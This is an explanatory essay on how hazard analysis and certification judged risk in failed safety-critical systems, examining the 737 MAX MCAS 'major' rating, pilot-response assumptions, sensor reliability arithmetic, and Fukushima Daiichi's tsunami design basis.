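# Failures of certified safety-critical systems as evidence on hazard-analysis judgment

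## What does hazard analysis do, and what does certification promise?

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm, and a judgment of how severe and how likely each harm is. Engineers use it for systems that can kill when they malfunction, such as aircraft, nuclear reactors, chemical plants, railways and medical machines. They do most of the work before the system enters service, and regulators rely on the results when they decide whether to allow its use.

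Three systems went through some form of this process and then failed badly. The Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner, crashed in 2018 and again in 2019 after MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that Boeing had rated unwanted MCAS activation as "major", a class for remote events that add to the crew's workload or reduce their control of the aircraft. The owner of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had protected it against a tsunami of only about six metres, and a much higher one struck in 2011. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave massive overdoses on six known occasions between 1985 and 1987. Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) reports that its makers had left any remaining software errors out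 of their safety analysis.

In each case, then, the analysts had judged a risk that included the eventual accident to be acceptable, remote, or outside what they had to consider. The question is how people following an accepted method arrived at a false reassurance, a judgment that a system is safe when it is not. The opposite error, a false alarm, leaves much less of a record because there is no accident to investigate. How often experts make either error matters beyond these industries because some safety engineers now apply the same methods to artificial intelligence and want others to act on their conclusions.

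### Four judgments, and what they rest on

A hazard analyst has to decide which hazards exist, how likely each is, how severe it would be, and whether the safeguards are enough. Measurement supports some of these decisions far better than others.

Finding hazards depends mostly on experience and imagination. Analysts look at past accidents and similar systems and try to think of what else could go wrong, but no data set lists the hazards of a machine that nobody has yet operated. The team assigns no severity or probability to a hazard it overlooks, so even careful calculations will omit it.

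Severity depends partly on physics, and engineers can calculate or simulate what an aircraft does when a control surface moves the wrong way. But the outcome often depends on people as well, so the analyst must judge whether a pilot or operator will notice the fault, understand it and act in time. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, is open about how much opinion this involves. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its current guidance for manufacturers, calls identifying and classifying failures "necessarily qualitative". The phrase goes back to *System Design and Analysis* (1988), the edition Boeing followed for the 737 MAX.

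Likelihood has the best data. Manufacturers know from long service how often a given type of valve, relay or sensor fails. Even so, the FAA warns that component failure rates are seldom precise enough for accurate estimates, which is why it states its limits as "on the order of" a figure and accepts a result up to three times too high for the rarest events. Two frequent contributors to accidents have no usable failure rate at all:

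- Crew error. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put a probability on pilots' mistakes. The analyst makes a yes-or-no judgment in place of a number: if the crew can recognise the failure and the response does not overload them, the analysis may proceed as though they will respond correctly.
- Software error. In 1988 the FAA held that nobody could feasibly assess how many errors, or what kinds, remain in a program after testing. Manufacturers follow prescribed development practices instead, and the more serious the consequences of a malfunction, the stricter the practices.

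Analysts do sometimes give software a failure rate anyway, and the figure looks no different from one based on tests of thousands of valves. After the Therac-25 accidents, its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), wrote a new analysis in which it gave every software event the same "generic" failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, or one failure in 10,000 hours. AECL justified the rate by the software's past performance and conceded that many of its results depended on the rate it chose. The commentary in *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* compares this to giving every possible failure of a car the same probability.

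Deciding whether the safeguards suffice involves two questions. The first is technical and concerns whether the safeguards will work when needed and whether a single event can defeat several of them. Tests and service records help answer it, though much of the case that the safeguards are independent rests on argument. The second is how much risk to accept, which no measurement can settle. Regulators usually set that level in advance, so individual analysts don't have to choose it.

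### The main methods

In aviation, hazard analysis starts with a functional hazard assessment (FHA). Engineers list what an aircraft's systems are supposed to do, ask what would happen if each function stopped or worked incorrectly, and give each failure a severity class. They do this before the detailed design exists, and the classes determine how much further analysis each system needs.

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works from the bottom up. The analyst takes each component in turn, supposes that it has failed in a particular way, and traces the effect on the whole system. The method covers single failures thoroughly but is weak on combinations. The FAA also cautions that analysts typically cover only the dominant ways a part can fail and may miss obscure ones, such as an intermittent short circuit that defeats the device monitoring it.

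An analyst builds a fault tree from the top down, starting with an unwanted event and working back to its causes, which are joined by AND gates where all must occur and OR gates where any one is enough. One starting event in AECL's later analysis of the Therac-25 was a high radiation dose per pulse. The branches end in basic events, such as a resistor failure, and the analyst can combine their probabilities. These basic events often come from an FMEA.

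Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) for process plants. A team goes through the plant's drawings section by section and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to flow, pressure and temperature. For "no flow" in a cooling line, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow and what would stop it. The quality of the result depends heavily on who is on the team.

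Nancy Leveson, co-author of the Therac-25 investigation, devised system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for accidents that can happen even when every part works as designed. The analyst maps who or what controls each process, then asks when it would be unsafe for the controller to give a control action, withhold it, give it too early or late, or stop it too soon. Such an analysis can reveal hazards from software that correctly carries out a bad requirement. STPA produces a list of unsafe actions and the constraints needed to prevent them, but it doesn't estimate probabilities.

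Of the hazard-analysis methods, probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) comes closest to expressing risk as a single number. Nuclear analysts start from an initiating event, such as the loss of outside power, and draw an event tree that branches wherever a safeguard works or fails. They use fault trees to estimate the probability of each branch. They then add up the frequencies of all the paths that end in damage to the reactor core, which gives an expected frequency of core damage per year of operation. That total covers only the initiating events they included.

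In a safety case, the developer or operator combines such pieces into an argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They break this claim into smaller ones and attach evidence to each. This makes the reasoning visible, so a reviewer can dispute a particular step, but an argument in this format can still be weak.

### Aviation's severity classes

Aviation ties severity to probability more explicitly than most fields do. The worse a failure's effect, the rarer the manufacturer must show it to be. The limits below come from the FAA's 2024 guidance, which sets no limit for an additional class of failures that have no effect on safety.

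| Severity class | Typical effect | Highest allowed probability per flight hour | Expected occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, well within the crew's abilities | About 10⁻³, with no calculation required | Once or more in the life of each aircraft |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in workload, possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ | Several times across a number of aircraft of the type |
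| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a crew too burdened to rely on, a few serious or fatal injuries | About 10⁻⁷ | A few times in the life of the whole fleet |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹, and no single failure may cause it | Never in the life of the whole fleet |

The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the 10⁻⁹ limit, one event in a billion flight hours, from a target of less than one accident in ten million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour) for all of an aircraft's systems together. It divides that target by 100, a round number chosen to make the calculation workable, because it assumes that a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident.

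Nobody can check such a limit by flying, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to log a billion hours. Manufacturers therefore calculate the figure from the failure rates of parts. Because the method is uncertain, the FAA generally considers a calculation alone insufficient and wants engineering judgment as well.

An early judgment about severity, based largely on opinion, determines how much scrutiny a system gets later and how much redundancy it must have. The allowed probability of a catastrophic failure is 10,000 times lower than that of a major one. For a major failure, the manufacturer can often rely on the record of similar equipment or on a qualitative assessment, while hazardous and catastrophic failures normally call for detailed analysis. The absolute ban on single failures applies only to the catastrophic class.

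The 1988 edition had only three classes. "Major" covered everything between minor and catastrophic, with the advice that more serious cases should be rarer. But for the 737 MAX, Boeing used a separate "hazardous" class between major and catastrophic, as the NTSB noted.

### A small fault tree

Suppose that a storage tank has two automatic valves, either of which can stop the inflow when the tank is full. Each valve fails to close once in 1,000 demands. The tank overflows only if both fail, so the two failures meet at an AND gate. If they are independent, the analyst multiplies them:

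10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶, or one overflow in a million demands.

Now suppose that 1% of each valve's failures come from a shared cause that disables both valves at once, such as a power cut or a technician setting both wrongly. The tank can now overflow in two ways, so the tree needs an OR gate. The valves can fail separately, with probability (0.99 × 10⁻³)², or about 0.98 × 10⁻⁶. The shared cause can also disable both, with probability 0.01 × 10⁻³, which is 10⁻⁵. The total is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, eleven times the original answer, and the shared cause accounts for nine-tenths of it.

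Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several safeguards that the analysis had treated as independent. Adding more hardware of the same kind barely helps. A third valve exposed to the same power cut would reduce the chance of all three failing separately to about 10⁻⁹, but the total would stay at roughly 10⁻⁵. The 1% is also the hardest number in the example to obtain, because shared failures are rare and a new design has no history of them. An analyst who forgets the shared cause gets 10⁻⁶, and checking the arithmetic won't reveal the mistake.

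The FAA counts any set of failures that an aircraft manufacturer cannot show to be independent as a "single failure", so a common cause that could bring down an aircraft falls under the same ban as one broken part that could do so. The FAA's examples of common causes include fire, loss of power, a faulty sensor that feeds several systems, mistakes in the design requirements and events outside the aircraft. The rule sensibly puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, but it still depends on somebody having thought of the cause.

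### What approval meant in each field

An aircraft type certificate records the regulator's finding that a design meets the applicable rules. According to the NTSB, the manufacturer and its suppliers carry out the safety assessments, and the FAA reviews and accepts them. Both sides rely on judgment. In the first edition of its guidance, in 1982, the FAA wrote that analytical tools should "supplement, but not replace" the judgment of its certification staff. The FAA now looks for convincing evidence that a catastrophic failure will not occur in service, provided that the manufacturer builds to the approved design and airlines fly and maintain the aircraft by the approved procedures. This is a strong promise, but it depends on how well the safety assessments identified the possible failures.

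A reactor licence has traditionally centred on a design basis, the set of events that the plant must withstand, such as certain equipment failures, a pipe break, or an earthquake or tsunami of a stated size. The operator submits an analysis to show that the plant would cool its fuel and contain its radioactive material in each of these events, and the regulator reviews the analysis. The licence is therefore a promise of protection only against events within the design basis. The plant may or may not have any margin for events outside it, and setting the design basis is itself a judgment about which events are too unlikely to design for.

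The Therac-25 reached American hospitals through a less demanding review. The US Food and Drug Administration's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record lists the machine as "substantially equivalent" on 22 March 1983. Under this procedure, a manufacturer had to show that its device was at least as safe and effective as one already lawfully on sale. A stricter process, premarket approval, involved a scientific review of the device's own safety and effectiveness, but the great majority of devices did not need it. According to Leveson and Turner, AECL produced its original safety analysis that same month. Because clearance was based on comparison with an older product, the agency could clear a machine without examining the new ways it might fail. The 737 MAX was certified, and a licensed reactor can fairly be called certified, but for the Therac-25 the word means little more than permission to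 sell.

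## Why was an MCAS failure on the 737 MAX rated only "major"?

MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, moved the 737 MAX's horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing rated an unwanted activation "major" because it expected pilots to notice the movement at once and correct it. This judgment about pilots determined how closely anyone had to examine the sensor that MCAS relied on.

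### What MCAS did

The MAX was a new version of the 737 Next Generation (NG), with larger engines in reshaped housings. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, gives two reasons for adding MCAS. First, Boeing's early tests showed that the engines would affect handling at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air), and certification rules did not allow the pitch controls to become lighter as the aircraft approached a stall. Second, Boeing wanted the MAX to handle enough like the NG that pilots could switch to it without simulator training.

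MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted. When the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, the software moved the stabiliser nose-down by up to 2.5 degrees, at 0.27 degrees per second. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels. But using those switches also reset MCAS, so if the measured angle was still too high, the software moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. Pilots could also disconnect the electric motor with two cutout switches, but then had to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel.

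The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time and did not compare their readings. Each of the two flight control computers took its reading from the sensor on its own side, and the computers alternated in running MCAS from flight to flight.

### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, engineers in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, and KNKT concluded that the repair company had most likely miscalibrated it. On that evening's flight to Jakarta, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started at take-off and continued until landing. Airspeed and altitude warnings also appeared. Once the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. After 12 activations the captain used the cutout switches, and the crew flew on to Jakarta,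 trimming the aircraft with the hand wheel. The captain's written reports mentioned neither the stick shaker nor the cutout switches.

The next morning the same aircraft took off with a different crew as Lion Air flight 610. The false reading set off the stick shaker and then MCAS, and the NTSB counts more than 20 automatic nose-down movements over six minutes. The captain countered them with the trim switches, then handed control to the first officer without explaining how much trimming the aircraft needed. The first officer trimmed too little. By the end the pull on the column had reached 103 pounds, above the 75 pounds the rules allow for short periods, and the aircraft was still descending. The crash killed all 189 people on board.

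Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, after the reading from its left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right sensor's. By then the FAA had directed pilots to use the cutout switches in this situation, and the flight data indicate that the crew did so after the second activation. But the stabiliser was still too far nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. They appear to have turned the electric motor back on about half a minute before impact. MCAS then moved the stabiliser again and the aircraft dived, killing all 157 people on board. The two crashes together killed 346 people.

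### From a simulator test to a severity class

Boeing first assessed the hazard in late 2012, with pilots in a motion simulator. It considered MCAS moving the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees, which was then the most it could move in one activation, and by as much as a three-second stabiliser runaway would. According to KNKT, Boeing rated both "major" in the normal flight envelope, the range of speeds and manoeuvres in routine flight. In the wider operational envelope, which includes manoeuvres such as a steadily tightening turn, it rated unwanted activation "hazardous".

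The assessment relied on four assumptions about pilots, which the NTSB lists:

- They would readily recognise an uncommanded movement and could override it with the normal controls, without a specific procedure.
- Overriding it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to remove the extra force on the column, by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
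- They would follow the emergency procedures they had learned by heart.

Boeing used these assumptions for the flight controls of all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. But the guidance only set out what a manufacturer could assume, and the simulator sessions gave Boeing a chance to find out whether the assumptions held for this failure.

In the sessions, Boeing's engineers moved the stabiliser directly, at the rate and for the time that MCAS would have, instead of reproducing a sensor failure. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and watched the nose drop. A bad sensor would also have set off the stick shaker and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing told the NTSB that it had wanted to study the response to the movement regardless of its cause. This left out the main reason a pilot might fail to recognise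 the problem. KNKT thinks the noise of the stick shaker could even have kept the Lion Air crew from hearing the trim wheel spin.

The crew also lacked an alert that the certified design was supposed to include. An "AOA DISAGREE" message should have appeared when the two angle-of-attack sensors' readings differed, but the software displayed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which Lion Air had not chosen. Boeing learned of the mistake after the MAX entered service, decided that it did not affect safety, and scheduled the correction for the next display software update.

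### Four times the authority

In March 2016 Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser at low speeds from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, because flight tests had shown that it needed to move further. At 0.27 degrees per second, the stabiliser would have reached the old limit in just over two seconds and stopped before a pilot who took four seconds to respond had acted. With the new limit it could keep moving for about nine seconds, which fits the nine- and ten-second movements that the flight recorders captured at the start of both accident sequences.

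Boeing reviewed the hazard ratings and left them unchanged. Its engineers reasoned that high-speed flight remained the critical case, and the high-speed limit had risen only to 0.65 degrees. The published accounts conflict on whether anyone tried the new low-speed limit of 2.5 degrees in the simulator. KNKT's report says in one passage that pilots evaluated it there and rated it "minor", but says in its analysis that Boeing never simulated it. According to the NTSB, pilots re-evaluated the hazard in the simulator after the change. None of these accounts describes a test that combined the larger movement with the alerts from a failed sensor.

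Engineers and test pilots at Boeing discussed repeated activation and judged it no worse than a single one, because they assumed the crew would fully re-trim the aircraft each time. If the crew does less than that, the error accumulates. The stabiliser could travel at most 4.2 degrees nose-down, so two uncorrected activations of 2.5 degrees would reach the stop. Under the original limit, it would have taken seven. If a crew removes 1.5 degrees after every activation and leaves 1 degree in place, the third activation starts from 2 degrees and reaches the stop, even though the pilots have responded every time.

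Another change to the controls made a partial response more likely. On the 737, pulling back on the column normally interrupts an electric command that moves the stabiliser nose-down. Boeing disabled this feature while MCAS was operating because it would have prevented MCAS from working. Every crew pulled back first, but this no longer stopped the stabiliser.

### The analysis that "major" made unnecessary

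Boeing did not have to carry out an FMEA or a fault tree analysis for a "major" condition. KNKT argues that an FMEA could have exposed the dependence on one sensor, because the analyst would have asked what happens when that sensor reads too high. A fault tree would have started from the unwanted nose-down movement and shown that a single false reading was enough to cause it. If the design had required both sensors to agree, the tree would have had an AND gate at that point. KNKT notes that Boeing could have considered such a design but that the rating did not require it.

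Neither method would have corrected the rating automatically, because an analyst who still believed that pilots would cope could have recorded the reliance on a single sensor and left the rating unchanged. But an FMEA of the sensor would have listed the stick shaker, the false airspeed and the MCAS movement together as effects of the same fault, which the simulator tests had not combined.

Boeing did perform a broader analysis of single and multiple failures across the aircraft. For the angle-of-attack sensors, it examined a worst case in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. It treated these as independent events and found the combination improbable enough to satisfy the rules. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, criticises Boeing for assuming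 that this worst case covered all lesser ones and therefore not evaluating the failure of one sensor alone. Boeing also saw no need to update the analysis when it added MCAS, because it already counted the worst case as catastrophic. But a single false reading was much more likely than the double failure, and MCAS had made the consequences of a single false reading worse.

The panel also found a weakness in how Boeing handled the "hazardous" rating for the operational envelope. To meet the 10⁻⁷ limit for that class, Boeing multiplied the probability of an MCAS failure by 10⁻³, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be in that part of the envelope at the time. This meant the system itself could fail as often as once in 10,000 hours (10⁻⁴), ten times the rate allowed for a "major" condition. The panel thought the FAA had meant the 10⁻³ figure for choosing which flight tests to run, not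 for this kind of calculation.

The panel also had the impression that Boeing used its FHA reports to document a design it had already chosen. Boeing updated the NG's assessments for the MAX. Its engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a version was already on a military tanker based on the 767. They analysed the software when it still had only values for high-speed flight, as on the tanker. The panel found no documented safety analysis of the two later revisions, including the one that Boeing certified.

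### Was the sensor too unreliable?

Boeing's own records allow a rough check. Over 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, the company counted 25 stick-shaker activations during or shortly after take-off on 737s, mostly because of failed angle-of-attack sensors. That gives

25 ÷ 240,000,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour,

or about one event in ten million hours. KNKT also made an estimate for the MAX alone. It assumed that 250 aircraft had each flown 2,000 hours by the time of the Lion Air crash, a total of 500,000 flight hours. With two sensors per aircraft, that makes a million sensor-hours and one known failure, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.

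| Severity class | Highest allowed probability per hour | 737 fleet record, about 10⁻⁷ | KNKT's MAX estimate, 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | Passes by a factor of 100 | Passes by a factor of 10 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | At the limit | Fails by a factor of 10 |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | Fails by a factor of 100 | Fails by a factor of 1,000 |

KNKT gives the limit for "major" as 10⁻⁷ when it describes the 1988 guidance, but as 10⁻⁵ when it assesses MCAS. The 10⁻⁵ figure fits the four-class scale that Boeing used.

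The fleet record deserves more weight than the MAX estimate. A single failure in a million hours is compatible with a true rate from about 3 × 10⁻⁸ to 6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, so it cannot show that the MAX's sensors were worse than those on older 737s. The fleet figure is also approximate. It leaves out failures later in flight, and it includes failures on both sides of the aircraft although MCAS used one sensor at a time.

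These uncertainties don't change the result under either classification. If the failure had been rated "catastrophic", the design would have failed anyway, because one fault was enough to trigger MCAS. Under the "major" rating Boeing chose, the sensor was comfortably reliable enough, and better failure data would not have revealed a problem. The mistake was in the estimate of what would happen after the sensor failed. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour means a failure roughly every three years, which is tolerable only if crews almost always recover.

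If the sensor fails at 10⁻⁷ per hour and one crew in 100 then loses the aircraft, the crash rate is 10⁻⁷ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is the catastrophic limit. At least 99 crews in 100 would therefore have had to save the aircraft to meet that limit, even if the rules had permitted a single failure to cause a crash. Only one crew did in the three flights that KNKT and the NTSB describe. Three flights are far too few to estimate a success rate, but two losses in three flights are very hard to reconcile with 99%.

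### How quickly do pilots respond?

KNKT writes that Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review puts the figure at four seconds, one to recognise a malfunction and three to react. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, also uses four seconds.

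The guidance came from flight testing, where it called for test pilots to wait before correcting a fault they knew was coming, to allow for the slower response of an ordinary crew. Manufacturers then seem to have used the same interval to predict how soon airline pilots would respond correctly. In four seconds MCAS would move the stabiliser about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.

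The panel found no studies that supported the guidance. It traced the three-second reaction time to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. FAA studies of general-aviation pilots had recorded delays of many seconds and sometimes minutes. Those pilots are not a close match for airline crews, but a NASA study of airline pilots also found much longer reaction times than the guidance gave, even for events the pilots expected.

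According to the House committee, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and judged the outcome catastrophic. The test showed that the severity class depended on how quickly the pilot responded, although one slow response does not show what a typical crew would do. An assessment that assumed a four-second response could not reflect that dependence.

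The recordings from the Lion Air aircraft show that both captains reacted quickly to the first activation. On the flight before the crash, the captain reacted in two to three seconds, and on flight 610 the captain pulled back on the column in less than two. Up to that point, the assumption was accurate. But the flight 610 captain did not use electric trim until the stabiliser had been moving for ten seconds, and at the second activation he took eight. He was responding to the force on the column and had no reason to suspect a system that his manuals did not describe.

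The crew on the earlier flight needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem and use the cutout switches. Comparing this with three seconds somewhat exaggerates Boeing's error, because Boeing did not expect pilots to diagnose MCAS that quickly. It expected them to control the aircraft first and believed that, if they did, they would not need the cutout switches. KNKT rejects that belief because only the switches stopped the repeated movements on the earlier flight.

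Boeing's defenders can point to serious mistakes by others, which help to explain why flight 610 crashed but do less to justify the rating. The rules required that a pilot be able to counter the failure without exceptional skill, and the hazard assessment was supposed to allow for ordinary crews. KNKT found that the first officer had a record of difficulty in handling aircraft and could not recall the checklist that the captain asked for. The previous captain's incomplete report left the engineers and the next crew without important information, and the airline's maintenance had failings too. The Ethiopian pilots knew about the cutout switches and used them. The panel noted that the hand wheel becomes harder to turn the faster an aircraft flies and the further it is out of trim, so a crew that used the switches too early could find it hard to trim the aircraft by hand.

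### Who asked about the single sensor?

The House committee describes a 2015 message in which a Boeing engineer, who was authorised to check compliance on the FAA's behalf, asked whether the failure of one angle-of-attack sensor would leave MCAS vulnerable. The committee found that Boeing had not told the FAA about the question or about the test pilot's slow reaction.

Boeing told the FAA's flight-test staff about MCAS's higher authority before the certification flights and described it in a system document. But it did not update the stabiliser safety assessment, so KNKT thinks the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had spread its description of MCAS over several documents, and that the hazard assessment reached the FAA too late to influence the design. The FAA received a summary without the assumptions behind it,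 which remained in Boeing's internal papers.

The FAA at first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review, then delegated them to Boeing. The panel believes that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. The panel is judging in hindsight, and FAA reviewers who accepted the same four assumptions might have accepted the same rating. But MCAS used the stabiliser for a new purpose, to change how heavy the column felt, and the panel believes a formal FAA review of this new use would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that the column controls.

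Pilots were told the least about MCAS. In March 2016, the same month it decided to increase MCAS's authority, Boeing proposed leaving the system out of the flight crew manual and the training on differences from the NG. It reasoned that MCAS worked automatically, that crews would not normally encounter it, and that existing procedures covered any failure. The FAA agreed. The hazard assessment thus relied on pilots recognising a fault quickly, while a separate decision removed information that would have helped them do so. KNKT concluded that knowing about MCAS would have improved the Lion Air crew's chances.

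### The forecast after the first crash

After the Lion Air accident, the FAA could no longer treat correct pilot response as a certainty. In December 2018 it estimated that leaving MCAS unchanged would result in about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, according to the House committee. But it had issued its directive on the cutout switches in November and was working with Boeing on new software, so it let the aircraft keep flying and relied on pilots to contain the hazard until the software was ready. It grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the Ethiopian crash.

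The FAA's reply is that such analyses tend to overstate risk. This is plausible in general, because analysts who lack data often choose the more cautious value, but it is difficult to apply here, since the second crash came about three months after the estimate. One crash cannot prove that the estimate of 15 was accurate, but it does not support the view that 15 was too high. The FAA's interim protection also relied on another untested assumption about pilots, that a revised procedure would be enough.

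In 2022 the US National Academies reviewed the method the FAA had used, in *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology*. They recommended treating human performance and the uncertainty in the results more systematically. Both are relevant to the MAX forecast, which depended heavily on how often crews would fail and was based on almost no direct experience.

### What has changed since

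Boeing first redesigned the software to allow only one MCAS movement for each high angle-of-attack event and to limit its size so that pilots can always overcome it with the column. Boeing also restored the disagreement alert. With these changes, a crew no longer has to identify the fault and re-trim repeatedly before the aircraft becomes uncontrollable.

The NTSB was more concerned about the method, because manufacturers were still using it for other aircraft. It asked the FAA to make them consider every alert a failure could set off, for existing airliners as well as the MAX. It also asked for tested ways to check assumptions about pilots, and for cockpit systems that direct a crew to the most urgent action. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had reported that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error in a particular design, and that the qualitative alternatives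 were not very satisfactory.

In 2024 the FAA replaced its main system safety rule with one that sets common criteria for assessments across an aircraft's systems and puts tighter limits on hidden failures that leave an aircraft one fault away from disaster. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had complained that delays in rulemaking let manufacturers rely on "geriatric guidance" from 1988. The 2024 guidance includes a test for when an analyst can assume that a crew will respond correctly. An analyst applying it to MCAS would have found it hard to leave out the stick shaker and the conflicting instruments, but would still have had to decide whether a crew would pass the test.

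## Why was Fukushima Daiichi protected against a tsunami of only about six metres?

The mistake at Fukushima Daiichi was in the choice of earthquakes to consider, an earlier step than the one Boeing's analysts got wrong when they misjudged how pilots would respond to an unwanted stabiliser movement. The engineers who estimated the largest tsunami relied on past earthquakes, and the records contained no great earthquake at the deep-sea trench directly off Fukushima. In 2008 the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), made a trial calculation for such an earthquake and got a tsunami height of up to 15.7 metres. TEPCO asked for further study and had not strengthened the plant against a wave of that size when the tsunami struck on 11 March 2011.

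### The height in the licence and its revisions

When TEPCO applied to build the first reactor in the 1960s, Japan had no guideline for choosing a design tsunami, so TEPCO used the highest level on record. That was 3.122 metres, which a tide gauge at Onahama port, 50 kilometres to the south, had measured after the 1960 earthquake in Chile. (Engineers measure heights at the plant from a local reference level about 0.7 metres below mean sea level in Tokyo Bay.) In *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, the tsunami researchers Synolakis and Kânoğlu (2015) argue that giving a flood estimate to the nearest millimetre implies false accuracy.

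The natural ground stood 30 to 35 metres above the sea. TEPCO removed more than 20 metres of soil and rock and built Units 1 to 4 at 10 metres, Units 5 and 6 at 13 metres, and the seawater pumps at only 4 metres. It did this mainly to reduce the cost of pumping cooling water uphill, according to *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), although it also wanted firm foundations and easy access from the sea. If the assumed tsunami height of 3.1 metres had been right, Units 1 to 4 would have had almost seven metres to spare.

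TEPCO increased its estimate to 5.7 metres in 2002, using a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, and to 6.1 metres in 2009, when it had better data on the seabed and tides. Both estimates were higher than the ground the pumps stood on. TEPCO raised the pump motors, but the IAEA could not establish whether it had protected all the related equipment. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), neither requested nor reviewed these reassessments, and the design basis in the licence was still 3.122 metres on the day of the accident.

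| Year | Basis of the estimate | Height in metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Tide record of the 1960 Chile tsunami | 3.1 |
| 2002 | Civil engineers' method | 5.7 |
| 2008 | Trial with an 1896 earthquake moved to the trench off Fukushima | 8.4 to 10.2 in front of the reactors, up to 15.7 at the southern end of the site |
| 2008–2009 | Trial with the earthquake of 869 | 8.7 to 9.2 in front of the reactors |
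| 2009 | Civil engineers' method with newer seabed and tide data | 6.1 |
| 2011 | The actual tsunami, reconstructed afterwards | 13.1 at the shore, about 15.5 on the site |

The last row has two figures because water running up a slope can rise well above its height at the shore. The 6.1 metres should therefore be compared with the 13.1 metres, and the 15.7 with the 15.5.

### How the 2002 method worked

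The Japan Society of Civil Engineers' *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2002) was a real advance on reading a height off a tide gauge. It required engineers to simulate many possible tsunamis and design for the worst:

1. Find the past tsunamis that affected the site most, model the fault behind each one, and check that the simulation reproduces the recorded heights.
2. Define a standard earthquake for each zone of the surrounding sea, with a size taken from the historical record.
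3. Vary the position, depth and angles of the fault within a reasonable range, and simulate a tsunami for each variation.
4. Choose the one that raises the water most at the site, and add a high tide. Do the same for the lowest water level, because the pumps need water to draw on.
5. Confirm that the result exceeds every known historical tsunami at the site, and that the simulated heights along the nearby coast exceed the recorded ones.

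TEPCO ran 145 tsunami simulations for Fukushima Daiichi. The worst result came from a 1938 earthquake off Fukushima, which TEPCO enlarged from magnitude 7.9 to 8 for the simulation. The 2011 earthquake had a magnitude of 9.0, which means it released about 32 times as much energy as the simulated one.

The Japan Society of Civil Engineers reported that its method gave heights averaging twice those of historical tsunamis. TEPCO's estimate of 5.7 metres was 1.8 times the height in the licence. But even doubling the historical maximum is safe only if that maximum is close to the height of the largest tsunami that could occur.

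The 145 simulations varied the details of earthquakes already on the list. The list covered eight zones along Japan's Pacific coast but included no source at the trench off Fukushima, where the Pacific plate slides beneath Japan. Large earthquakes had occurred farther north along the trench, and the 1938 earthquake had occurred closer to the coast, but nobody had a record of a great earthquake in this stretch. Without a past earthquake to copy, engineers had no source model (a description of the fault's size, position and movement) to put into the simulation, so the calculation included no tsunami from there. The final check couldn't reveal this omission because it compared the results with the same record.

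### What a few centuries of records can show

The tsunami heights that TEPCO relied on covered a few hundred years. Nuclear engineers usually want to protect a plant against natural events that happen about once in 10,000 years. A simple calculation shows how poorly these fit together. If an event happens on average once in 1,000 years, the chance that it does not occur in 400 years of records is

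(1 − 1/1,000)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67.

The record would contain no trace of a 1,000-year tsunami two times out of three, and no trace of a 10,000-year tsunami 96% of the time. Yet a plant that operates for 40 years has about a 4% chance of being hit by a 1,000-year tsunami, which is far too high for an accident this severe.

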